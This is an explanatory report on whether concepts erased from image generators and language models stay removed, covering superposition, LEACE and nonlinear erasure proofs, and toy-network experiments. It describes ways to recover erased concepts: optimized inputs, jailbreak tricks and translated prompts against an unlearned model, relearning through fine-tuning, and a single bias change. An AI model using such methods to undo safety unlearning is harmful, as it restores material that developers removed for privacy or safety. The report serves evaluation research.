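# How the way a concept is represented affects whether it can be durably removed from a model

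## What it means for a model to represent a concept and to lose it

Concept removal means changing a trained AI model so that it stops producing or revealing a particular thing, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, a fact or a person's details. Developers do it for copyright, privacy and safety reasons, mostly to finished models, because retraining a large model without the unwanted material is expensive. Some removals last, but others block only the most obvious requests, damage related concepts, or stop working after a little more training.

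One possible explanation is that the outcome depends on how the model originally represented the concept. Testing that idea requires defining some terms, because "the model knows what a horse is" and "the model has forgotten" can each describe several different states of a network.

In this report, a concept is anything a model can recognize or produce that someone may want removed. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) survey removal methods for image generators in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. Their examples of concepts include objects such as the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstract notions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as nudity. They say most of the methods assume that a model keeps its concepts at least partly separate, so a developer can remove one and leave the rest intact. If that is true of only some concepts, removal should work better for those.

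### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers called activations, multiplies it by numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list of activations to the next layer. One entry in such a list is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the billions in a large model and stay the same from one use to the next. The activations change with every prompt. A model's representation of a concept is the pattern of activations or weights that encodes the concept.

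A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in set proportions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the working hypothesis of much research in this area, that each feature of the input has its own direction. The activations are then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Much-cited evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

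If the hypothesis holds for a concept, researchers can measure the concept by projecting the activations onto its direction, and delete it by subtracting that projection.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000. Text and images contain far more than 1,000 things worth representing. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks handle this through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. The overlap can be small, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

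Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three arrows of length one start at the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. Each arrow represents a feature, say horse, bridge and snow, and the sheet represents a layer with two neurons. The dot product of any two arrows, which measures their overlap, is −1/2. If an input contains only a horse, with strength *t*, the activation is *t* times the horse arrow. Taking its dot product with each arrow gives readings of *t* for horse and −*t*/2 for both bridge and snow. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, sets both false readings to zero, so the layer carries three features in two dimensions without error.

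The scheme breaks down when features occur together. If horse, bridge and snow are all present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. Superposition is useful only when most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to represent five features of synthetic data in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when features occurred often, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to large models.

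The same arithmetic shows why removing one concept can damage another. To delete the horse direction from the sheet, we subtract every activation's component along it. A horse then reads as zero, as intended. But an input that contains only a bridge now reads as 3*t*/4 instead of *t*, because the subtraction also removes the part of the bridge arrow that lies along the horse arrow.

### What "localized" can mean

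Researchers often describe a concept as localized (represented by few units) or distributed (represented by many), but the description means little unless they specify which units.

Researchers who describe where a model represents a concept may mean its layers, neurons, weights, or directions in its activations. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) studies blocks, which are small groups of layers. It ranks the blocks of several image generators and finds copyrighted content concentrated in a few of them, while animals are spread across more of the model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) studies neurons. It uses probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations, and restricts each probe to a handful of neurons to find out how few are enough. Researchers who mean weights, the numbers stored in a model, are interested in how many of them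 a developer has to change.

A concept can be distributed across many neurons and still be localized to a single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues put two features on perpendicular directions, each lined up with one neuron, and then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a concept is spread as widely as possible across them, so that its direction has a weight of about 0.032 on each. Switching off any single neuron weakens the concept by a thousandth, while subtracting the one direction removes it completely.

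Anthropic, the AI company that published the work on toy models, has pointed out that "distributed" can refer either to composition, in which a representation combines separately meaningful parts such as a colour and a shape, or to superposition, in which unrelated features share the same space.

Probes, interventions and edits provide different kinds of evidence, which may not agree. A probe shows where someone can read a concept, an intervention shows which parts of the model affect the output, and a successful edit shows where changing the weights alters behaviour. The best-known intervention is causal tracing, in which a researcher corrupts an input, restores one internal part at a time, and sees which restoration brings back the original output.

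Because directions are unlabeled, researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the first network's activations. It encodes each set of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary of directions, then reconstructs the original activations from them. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to compare image generators before and after a removal. They train the dictionary only on the original model, then keep it fixed and use it to encode both models' activations. This lets them identify the features whose response to the target concept has weakened.

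Shi, Li and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can split one feature of a network across several dictionary entries. They also note that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A dictionary entry that activates on horses therefore only suggests a hypothesis about the model, which has to be checked by intervening on the entry.

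### The parts of a text-to-image model

Many removal experiments on images use Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. A denoiser starts from random noise and, at each of a few dozen steps, estimates the noise and removes some of it until a picture remains. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then expands into pixels.

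Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser connect the two. At each location in the unfinished image, such a layer computes a query from the image's activations. From each word of the prompt it computes a key and a value. It then compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and gives that location the corresponding mixture of values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

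Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The keys determine which words a position takes information from, and the values determine what that information is.

This makes cross-attention an obvious place to intervene, because a developer can break the link between the word "horse" and the picture of one by changing fairly few weights. But the denoiser may still be able to draw horses. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) base their account of erasure on this difference in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* In guidance-based avoidance, the model avoids the concept when a prompt names it, but may still be able to generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept by any route, but the risk of damaging related concepts is higher.

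Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a transformer, the architecture of most language models, as their denoiser instead of the older U-Net network. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), text flows one way into the image in a U-Net, whereas the newer models run attention over text and image as a single sequence, so the text vectors also pick up information about the picture in progress. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that older removal methods often fail on these models. Keys and values seem to keep their separate roles, at least in Flux. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), swapping the values between a cat prompt and a dog prompt changed the animal, while swapping the keys had little effect. Even so, findings about where Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeps a concept may not hold for current generators.

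### Styles and objects, tone and facts

Two kinds of concept recur in experiments on image generators. A style-like concept, such as a painter's manner, affects the whole image whatever its content. An object-like concept, such as a horse, is a particular thing with close relatives (donkeys and zebras) and a typical context (saddles and paddocks). Removing horses from a model might also damage its ability to generate donkeys and zebras, and a prompt for a saddle or paddock might still lead it to generate a horse. Styles have close relatives too, such as Monet's and Renoir's, but they aren't tied to particular scenery.

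Many concepts fit neither description well. Xie and colleagues use Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as an example of a visual style, but it is also a single picture of a particular village. Nudity and celebrities' faces are also hard to classify.

Language models may have a counterpart to this distinction. Tone pervades a text much as style pervades a painting, while a fact concerns a particular thing with neighbours and a usual context. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence that one tone-like property has a simple representation. It finds that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of whether a text is positive or negative. Removing that direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film-review sentences by 76%. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it only at commas, where the model had gathered the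 sentiment of the preceding words. Sentiment is therefore less localized by position in the text than by direction. These results don't show that tone behaves like style when someone tries to remove it. The comparison is an analogy between two quite different sorts of network, and it still needs testing.

### Erasing, editing and steering

Erasure means changing a model or its activations so that the model no longer produces or reveals a concept. Erasure by further training is usually called unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the standard terms in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The forget set is the data that the developer wants removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, which the model should keep. Usage varies between fields. Xie and colleagues use "machine unlearning" only for undoing the influence of particular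 training examples, and treat suppressing a meaning, such as a style, as a separate task.

Editing means changing selected weights so that a model gives a different answer or image for a concept. An edit might make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, or make an image generator draw a dog when the prompt calls for a cat. Editing can be used to erase a concept, but its success criterion is different, because the model only has to produce the new output instead of the old one.

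Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), for example, adds emotion directions at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the size of the original activations, and contrasts this with ablation, which removes an existing component. Some developers use steering as a form of unlearning, as in *Nullify* (2026), which needs no training. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the added vector. This may not matter to a company that keeps the weights private and serves the model over the internet.

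### Five tests of removal

The ordinary check on a removal uses direct prompts. A removal is durable if it also survives four more tests, each of which allows the tester to do more than the one before: indirect prompts, inspection of the model's activations, optimized inputs and further training.

The mildest test is a direct prompt that names the concept, after which a classifier or a person judges the output. Even this test needs a baseline other than zero, because a model that was never trained on the material will sometimes guess correctly. In the *Nullify* experiments, a model retrained without the forget set still included the correct answer in 8.5% of its replies to plain questions and 15.3% of its replies to fill-in-the-blank questions.

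Indirect prompts try to elicit the concept without asking for it outright. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that testing with a fixed list of prompts can overestimate how robust an erasure is, since concepts leak through hints and unusual combinations of words. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a language model whose developers had trained it to forget Harry Potter. They translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, tried known tricks for getting around safety training, and supplied the opening lines of the first book as context. Image models can also be tested with partial images. Lu and colleagues cover part of a picture and have the erased model fill the gap, or they run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with the erased one.

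Probes test a model's activations rather than its output. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of activations, to pick the right answer to two-choice questions about the books. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Shi, Li and colleagues store two rare features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear probe accounts for only half the variation in either feature, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

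A computer finds optimized inputs by searching for whatever brings the concept back. Textual inversion, the usual method for images, adjusts an artificial word vector until the erased model produces pictures like a set of examples. The results can reverse the conclusion drawn from direct prompts. Lu and colleagues found that after UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights by formula, a classifier recognized the erased concept in 4.4% of images from direct prompts and 71.2% of images from optimized ones.

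However, a strong enough search can put the answer into the input. Feng and colleagues calculated that this was possible in a published attack on a language model. The attack used 100 optimized tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, enough to encode roughly 1,500 bits, and the answers it recovered amounted to about 1,430 bits. The problem is worse for searches over soft tokens, which can be any vector and need not match a real word. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model unlearning, says these searches can draw nearly arbitrary text from a model and are therefore unreliable for auditing.

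Further training is the most severe test, because the tester can change the weights. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call resistance to further training "erasure persistence" and argue that it belongs alongside the two usual criteria, suppression of the target and preservation of everything else. The test can involve very little training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) limits training to 16 update steps and 128 examples.

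The choice of training data matters more than the amount when testing whether a concept has been removed. Training on the forget set may simply teach the concept again, so its return after training on other material is better evidence that unlearning left something behind. Such a return is also more likely to happen by accident, since people routinely adapt released models to their own purposes, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. But testers need to check that the material is really unrelated. Feng and colleagues took a model that predated a set of questions about invented authors, trained it on some of those questions, and found that it improved on questions about other invented authors. The model could not have remembered anything about these other authors, so the questions must have shared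 patterns that gave the answers away.

The order of the five is only a rough guide to severity. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* finds that attacks on a model's internals give a cautious estimate of what attacks through prompts can achieve. But Lu and colleagues found image generators that withstood optimized inputs fairly well and still completed a half-finished picture of the erased concept, so a removal that passes a harder test still needs to be checked with the easier ones.

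### Four candidate predictors

Four properties of a concept might tell a developer in advance how a removal will fare.

Concentration is how few layers, neurons, weights or directions carry the concept. A concentrated concept is probably easier to remove, though a small change may also be easier to undo. Overlap is how far the concept shares directions or activation regions with others. The example of the bridge, whose reading fell by a quarter, suggests that removing a concept with more overlap will do more damage to other concepts. Removal may also be less complete if developers hold back to avoid that damage.

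A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide the activations of inputs that contain it from those of inputs that do not. This differs from concentration in neurons, as the 1,000-neuron example shows. Linear separability could help removal because it gives a clear direction to subtract, or hurt it because a probe can easily find the same direction. Another property is the concept's kind, style-like or object-like, which anyone can judge without looking inside the model.

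A concept's kind, such as style or object, may well be a proxy for the other three properties. If styles occupy fewer layers than objects, or have fewer close neighbours, then an experiment in which styles are easier to erase gives little evidence of which property made the difference.

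## What proofs and small networks show about removing overlapping features

Nobody knows the true directions of the concepts in a large model, so when a removal fails or damages something else, it is hard to tell whether overlap was the cause. In a proof or a small network, the researcher chooses the directions and the angles between them, deletes one direction, and determines the effect on the others. But the conclusions depend on assumptions that real models may not meet.

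### Hiding a concept from every linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when a linear probe can detect a concept. Each input has activations *x* and a label *z*, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the covariance between *x* and *z* is zero, meaning that inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same average activations.

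"Beats" here means having a lower average loss under any convex loss function, a class that includes squared error and the logistic loss common in classifier training. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so two groups with the same average activations also have the same average score. Under a convex loss, replacing every score in a group with the group's average never increases that group's average loss (Jensen's inequality). Because the two groups share the same average score, this replacement gives every input the same score, so the probe can't beat a constant guess. If the average activations differ, a probe can beat the best constant guess by adding a small multiple of the input's position along the line between the two averages.

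The result is restricted to convex losses, so it doesn't cover the percentage of correct answers, which isn't one. Suppose four pictures of horses have readings of −3, 1, 1 and 1 along some direction, and four pictures without horses have readings of 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the condition holds, yet the rule "positive means horse" gets six of the eight right.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is an edit that makes the covariance zero. For a yes-or-no concept it is

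r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c is their covariance with the label. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) The formula amounts to rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance, subtracting the concept's direction there, and undoing the rescaling. Among all edits that consist of a linear map and a constant shift, it achieves zero covariance with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

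Suppose a layer has two neurons and half its inputs contain a horse. The average activation is (1, 0) with a horse and (−1, 0) without one, so μ is zero and c is (0.5, 0). If each neuron has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, the inverse of Σ has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. The formula subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first neuron and nothing from the second, which leaves (x₂/2, x₂). For example, an activation of (3, 2) becomes (1, 2).

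Subtracting the horse direction would set the first neuron to zero and give (0, 2). Both edits make the two averages equal, but LEACE keeps the part of the first neuron's value that can be predicted from the second. The average squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for subtraction.

### Nonlinear probes, other tasks and new weights

A nonlinear probe may still detect the concept. If inputs about horses have values of −2 and 2 equally often along a direction and all other inputs have a value of 0, both groups average zero, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could recover the concept in the same way. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, but each edit still protects only against linear probes.

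An edit can even make a concept easier for nonlinear probes to detect. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, warns of this in a version of LEACE that uses the true label of each input it edits. For example, if all readings were whole numbers and the edit subtracted 0.3 from those for horses and added 0.2 to the rest, the two groups' averages might match, but a nonlinear probe could recover the label from the decimals.

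LEACE also ignores what the activations are used for. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the unwanted concept correlates with a useful task. In its medical example, a hospital shares activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a tube.

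The hospital could aim for equal average activations between all patients with a tube and all patients without one, or only between those with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues proved that no edit can achieve both unless it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis. For example, suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 20% of patients without a tube. Suppose also that the average activation is m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and the others average 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. The difference is 0.6(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if m₁ equals m₀, and then no linear probe can detect the collapsed lung.

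LEACE makes the averages equal over all patients, so it has to lose the diagnosis or leave the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the unwanted attribute remained detectable after LEACE among images with the same task label, for all four image models. An audit could miss this. In the X-ray tests, an attack on the edited activations was worse at predicting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggests that the removal worked, but the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis. A developer who erases horses and wants to keep saddles would face the same conflict, because the two appear together.

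The guarantee also depends on particular data and weights. He and colleagues note that it is exact only for the examples the developer used to fit the edit. In the two-neuron example, the edited activation depends entirely on the second neuron, so if further training of the earlier layers moved the horse signal to that neuron, the edit would not remove it.

### Concepts that follow a curve

LEACE removes a single direction for a yes-or-no concept, but many concepts take up several. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, examined how Llama 2-7b, an open language model, represents the release dates of songs, films and books. He took 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020 and searched for all the functions of the date that a linear probe could predict from the model's activations. The dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and five of the fitted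 functions roughly separate the decades. Places in the United States lie on a bent sheet, and 32 functions roughly separate many of the states. When Modell steered the activations along the date curve, he could influence which year the model gave for a work.

A simplified curve shows why this is a problem for erasure. Rescale the years so that 1950 is −1, 1985 is 0 and 2020 is 1, and suppose the model represents year *t* as the point (*t*, *t*²). If the years are evenly spread, *t* and *t*² have zero covariance, so LEACE deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. No linear probe can now predict the year. But *t*² still gives the distance from 1985, so a probe can tell a 1985 song from a 1950 song, though not a 1950 song from a 2020 song.

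A developer can respond by adding labels, such as one for each decade, and removing a direction for each, but this takes away more of the space that other concepts use. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents a method in which the developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The method then tries to give every concept group the same distribution within those dimensions. The fewer dimensions the method kept, the harder the concept was to recover.

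### Hiding a concept from every probe

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive if no probe of any kind is to detect the concept. If *X* is the original activation, *A* the concept and *Z* the edited activation, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information the edited activation carries about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the concept is known. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two with a horse and two without. Identifying one of the four takes two bits. Knowing whether there is a horse leaves one bit of uncertainty, so a perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. An edit reaches this limit if it sends the first activation of each pair to one point and the second to another.

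For a yes-or-no concept, the limit requires giving up at most one bit of information, which is very little in a layer with thousands of neurons. In practice, it is hard to find an edit that comes close to this limit and keeps the remaining information usable. On synthetic data, LEACE kept most of the information but left the concept detectable with nonlinear probes. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the concept but compressed the activations into a small region, losing much of the other information.

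Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much task accuracy is lost as a concept is removed. One of their tests uses short biographies, with gender as the concept to remove and the person's profession, out of 28, as the information to keep. Their method, Obliviator, removes the concept in stages. After each stage, they train several nonlinear probes to detect the concept and record the best result. Across three datasets, the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator reduced it to chance but also lowered accuracy on the task.

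Erasing gender reduced accuracy on professions less with activations from Llama and DeepSeek than with those from the older BERT and GPT-2. With DeepSeek, when the method could also use the profession labels, gender detection fell to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models keep gender and profession more separate, so removing one does less damage to the other. If they are right, this supports the idea that overlap predicts the damage. But they inferred the separation largely from how well erasure worked. A real test would measure overlap first and then use it to predict the loss of accuracy.

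A better method can remove a concept with less loss of other information, without changing how the model represents it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the concept's label. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the compressed version and the label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is fully independent of the label, no probe can recover the concept from the compressed version, which also keeps as much other information as possible.

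When gender detection on BERT's activations was reduced to about chance, their method kept about 74% accuracy on professions, while Obliviator kept 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. So at least 13 points of Obliviator's loss came from the method rather than from BERT's representation.

The proof assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. This assumption fails for tubes and collapsed lungs, which are correlated. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in their simulations, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

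### The cost of keeping a nearby direction

In the example with the horse and bridge directions at 120 degrees, subtracting the horse direction reduced the bridge reading by a quarter. A different linear map can delete the horse feature and leave the bridge reading unchanged, as long as the two directions don't lie on the same line. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the minimum penalty for doing this.

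Let *u* be the direction to keep and *v* the direction to delete, both of length one, with cosine ρ between them. The map P has to satisfy P*u* = *u* and P*v* = 0. We can split *u* into a part along *v* and a part along *s*, a vector of length one perpendicular to *v*:

u = ρv + √(1−ρ²) · s

Applying P to both sides removes the part along *v* and leaves *u* = √(1−ρ²) · P*s*, so P*s* = *u*/√(1−ρ²). P therefore stretches *s* from length one to length 1/√(1−ρ²). The norm of a linear map is the most it stretches any vector of length one, so the norm of P is at least 1/√(1−ρ²). Samanta and colleagues also construct a map that achieves this minimum.

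The minimum is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.29 at 0.9, and 7.09 at 0.99. Noise and other features that lie along *s* grow by at least the same factor. A developer who rules out any amplification has to accept damage to *u*. If the norm is 1 and *v* is deleted completely, *u* must move by at least 13% of its length at a cosine of 0.5 and by at least 56% at 0.9.

Opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so *u* = −*v*. Any linear map that sends *v* to zero also sends *u* to zero, so no amount of amplification can recover *u*.

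Even when an edit can delete one feature of a pair and preserve the other, it may distort other features. In the two-dimensional example, the horse, bridge and snow arrows add up to zero, so snow equals minus horse minus bridge. A map that deletes horse and preserves bridge therefore turns the snow arrow into minus the bridge arrow. If we read the activation with the original arrows, an input that contains only snow now reads as half-strength snow and half-strength horse.

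### Silencing one feature out of sixteen

A decoder with ReLUs can still read opposite directions separately, as in the earlier example of two features stored as +1 and −1. If features A and B are stored this way, training can suppress the output for B without affecting the output for A. Samanta and colleagues tested whether B could still be recovered afterward.

Their network takes 16 features, each present with a probability of 10% and at a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses these 16 numbers into four, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original 16. For each output, the decoder takes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant called a bias and applies a ReLU. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the angle between A and B and kept the encoder fixed. They ran 1,500 models, with 100 random starts at each of 15 angles from perpendicular to opposite.

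After teaching the decoder to reconstruct its inputs, they trained it further on a loss that punishes any output for B:

L = average of (1/16) · Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²

Here xᵢ is the true strength of feature *i* and x̂ᵢ is the network's output for it. The sum still includes the reconstruction error for B, but the penalty has 16 times its weight. For an input where B has strength *t*, the loss is lowest when the output for B is *t*/17. The network could shrink its output this way and still distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it just as well. In practice, training mostly pushed the output to zero.

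The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without B. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 100 models where A and B were opposite, the average after suppression was 0.505. Restoring only the bias for B's output to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815. In all 100 models, B still contributed positively to its own output, but the new bias kept the total below zero, so the ReLU set it to zero.

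The restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. Perfect recovery was impossible because A and B are opposite features and cancel each other. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

A separate set of 30 models with opposite directions allows a direct comparison with edits to the representation:

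| Treatment | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Subtracting B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Training B's output to be silent | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
| The same, then restoring B's bias | 0.820 | 0.0203 |

LEACE removed B from the output but more than doubled the error on A, to about what it would be if the network never reported A. Training the output to omit B did not harm A, but changing one number brought much of B back. A test that measured only B's output would rate the two removals as equally good.

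A control experiment shows why a larger output doesn't prove recovery. The researchers replaced the ReLU on B's output with an absolute value, so negative totals that the ReLU would have set to zero became positive outputs. B's output rose, but more for inputs with A alone than for inputs with B alone. Across mixed inputs, detection was 0.159, far worse than chance, and B's output averaged 0.766 when the input was empty.

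The angle between A and B made almost no difference to recovery. Restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817 at all 15 angles. This is only weak evidence against overlap as a predictor of durability, because every model represented 16 features in four dimensions. B therefore always overlapped with something, even when it was perpendicular to A. The sweep varied B's overlap with only one of the 15 other features, so it provides little evidence about a concept that has a direction to itself.

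### Training on everything else

Fixing the encoder guarantees that B stays in the four compressed numbers, but ordinary unlearning does not guarantee this. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe's score on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

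The penalty on B's output accounts for little of the shrinkage in B's vector. To test its effect, they took the 30 suppressed models, let the encoder train, and split the loss into parts. Training on B's output alone reduced the vector only from 0.2 to 0.176. Training on only the other 15 outputs reduced it to 0.0025, even though B's output was not in the loss. When they repeated this second test with B absent from every input, the vector stayed at exactly 0.2.

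The pressure to remove B came mainly from the other features. B was statistically independent of them, so it disturbed their outputs without helping to predict them. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues proved that the extra error grows with the square of B's contribution to those outputs, and that training shrinks the part of B that interferes with them and leaves the rest unchanged. In this setting, overlap makes removal more thorough, which is the opposite of what one would expect if overlap only made developers more cautious about removal.

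In unlearned language models, by contrast, training on harmless, unrelated material sometimes brings the concept back. This may be because real concepts aren't independent. If representing horses helps a model predict saddles and paddocks, training on saddles and paddocks rewards it for keeping that representation. The proof excludes this case, and Samanta and colleagues point out that correlated features could lead training to preserve part of the target.

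Even the thorough removal left a faint trace of B. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible kind of nonlinear classifier, detected B with an AUROC of 0.722 after the encoder had trained and 0.718 after training on the other outputs alone, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the original compressed activations reduced both results to chance, while detection in the original models fell only to 0.915. Whether such a trace matters depends on how much noise a real network adds and on whether further training can amplify the trace, which the experiment didn't test.

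A feature's strength may also affect whether it survives. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained small networks on a sequence of artificial tasks and tracked how strongly each network represented each feature. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapping faded fastest, while strong ones mostly held up despite similar overlap. The forgetting was accidental, and the pattern comes from a very flexible curve fitted to the training runs, so for deliberate removal it is only a hypothesis. It does suggest that a developer who measures only the angles between concepts would miss the effect of their strength.

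### From four dimensions to four thousand

Small networks are most useful as counterexamples. If a feature can be recovered from even one network that no longer outputs it, then the absence of a feature from the output doesn't prove that the network has forgotten it. The proofs apply to models of any size that meet their conditions, so even in a large model, no linear map can remove one of two opposite directions and keep the other. But neither the proofs nor the small networks show how often large models meet those conditions.

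The angle bound depends heavily on dimension. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and keeping one while deleting the other requires a norm of only 1.0001. The required norm becomes large for concepts that a model has placed close together, perhaps horses and donkeys. But a concept in a crowded layer may also overlap slightly with thousands of others, and the two-direction bound doesn't account for their combined effect.

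Nonlinear probes probably matter more in crowded layers. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover its features. The necessary width grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once for a single linear decoder, but roughly in proportion to that number for suitable nonlinear decoders. A layer can therefore be wide enough for a nonlinear decoder but too narrow for a linear one.

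Networks sometimes learn opposite pairs without researchers imposing them. When Samanta and colleagues let 1,200 networks learn their own encoders, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if they occurred independently and in 48% if they never occurred together. In a separate set of 30 models with learned encoders, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.540 to 0.658.

The result also depended on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias achieved only 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in language models, suppression made the outputs about 20 times smaller, but detection stayed at 0.851 without any repair because the relative size of the outputs still revealed the feature.

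Samanta and colleagues also tried restoring the bias in a small language model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The average probability of the suppressed token rose from 0.31% to 0.35%. They don't count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability, even if the model has retained nothing about when to use it.

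## Language models: whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

A researcher who builds a network with 16 features can choose where each feature goes, but a developer who wants to remove a fact from a language model with billions of weights, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, has to find it first. Developers have often used causal tracing to find facts and choose which layers to edit. This makes sense only if edits work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact, which researchers can test by editing the same fact at many layers.

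### Tracing the Space Needle

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one list of activations for each token. Every layer adds two things to the list:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running sum of the layers' contributions.

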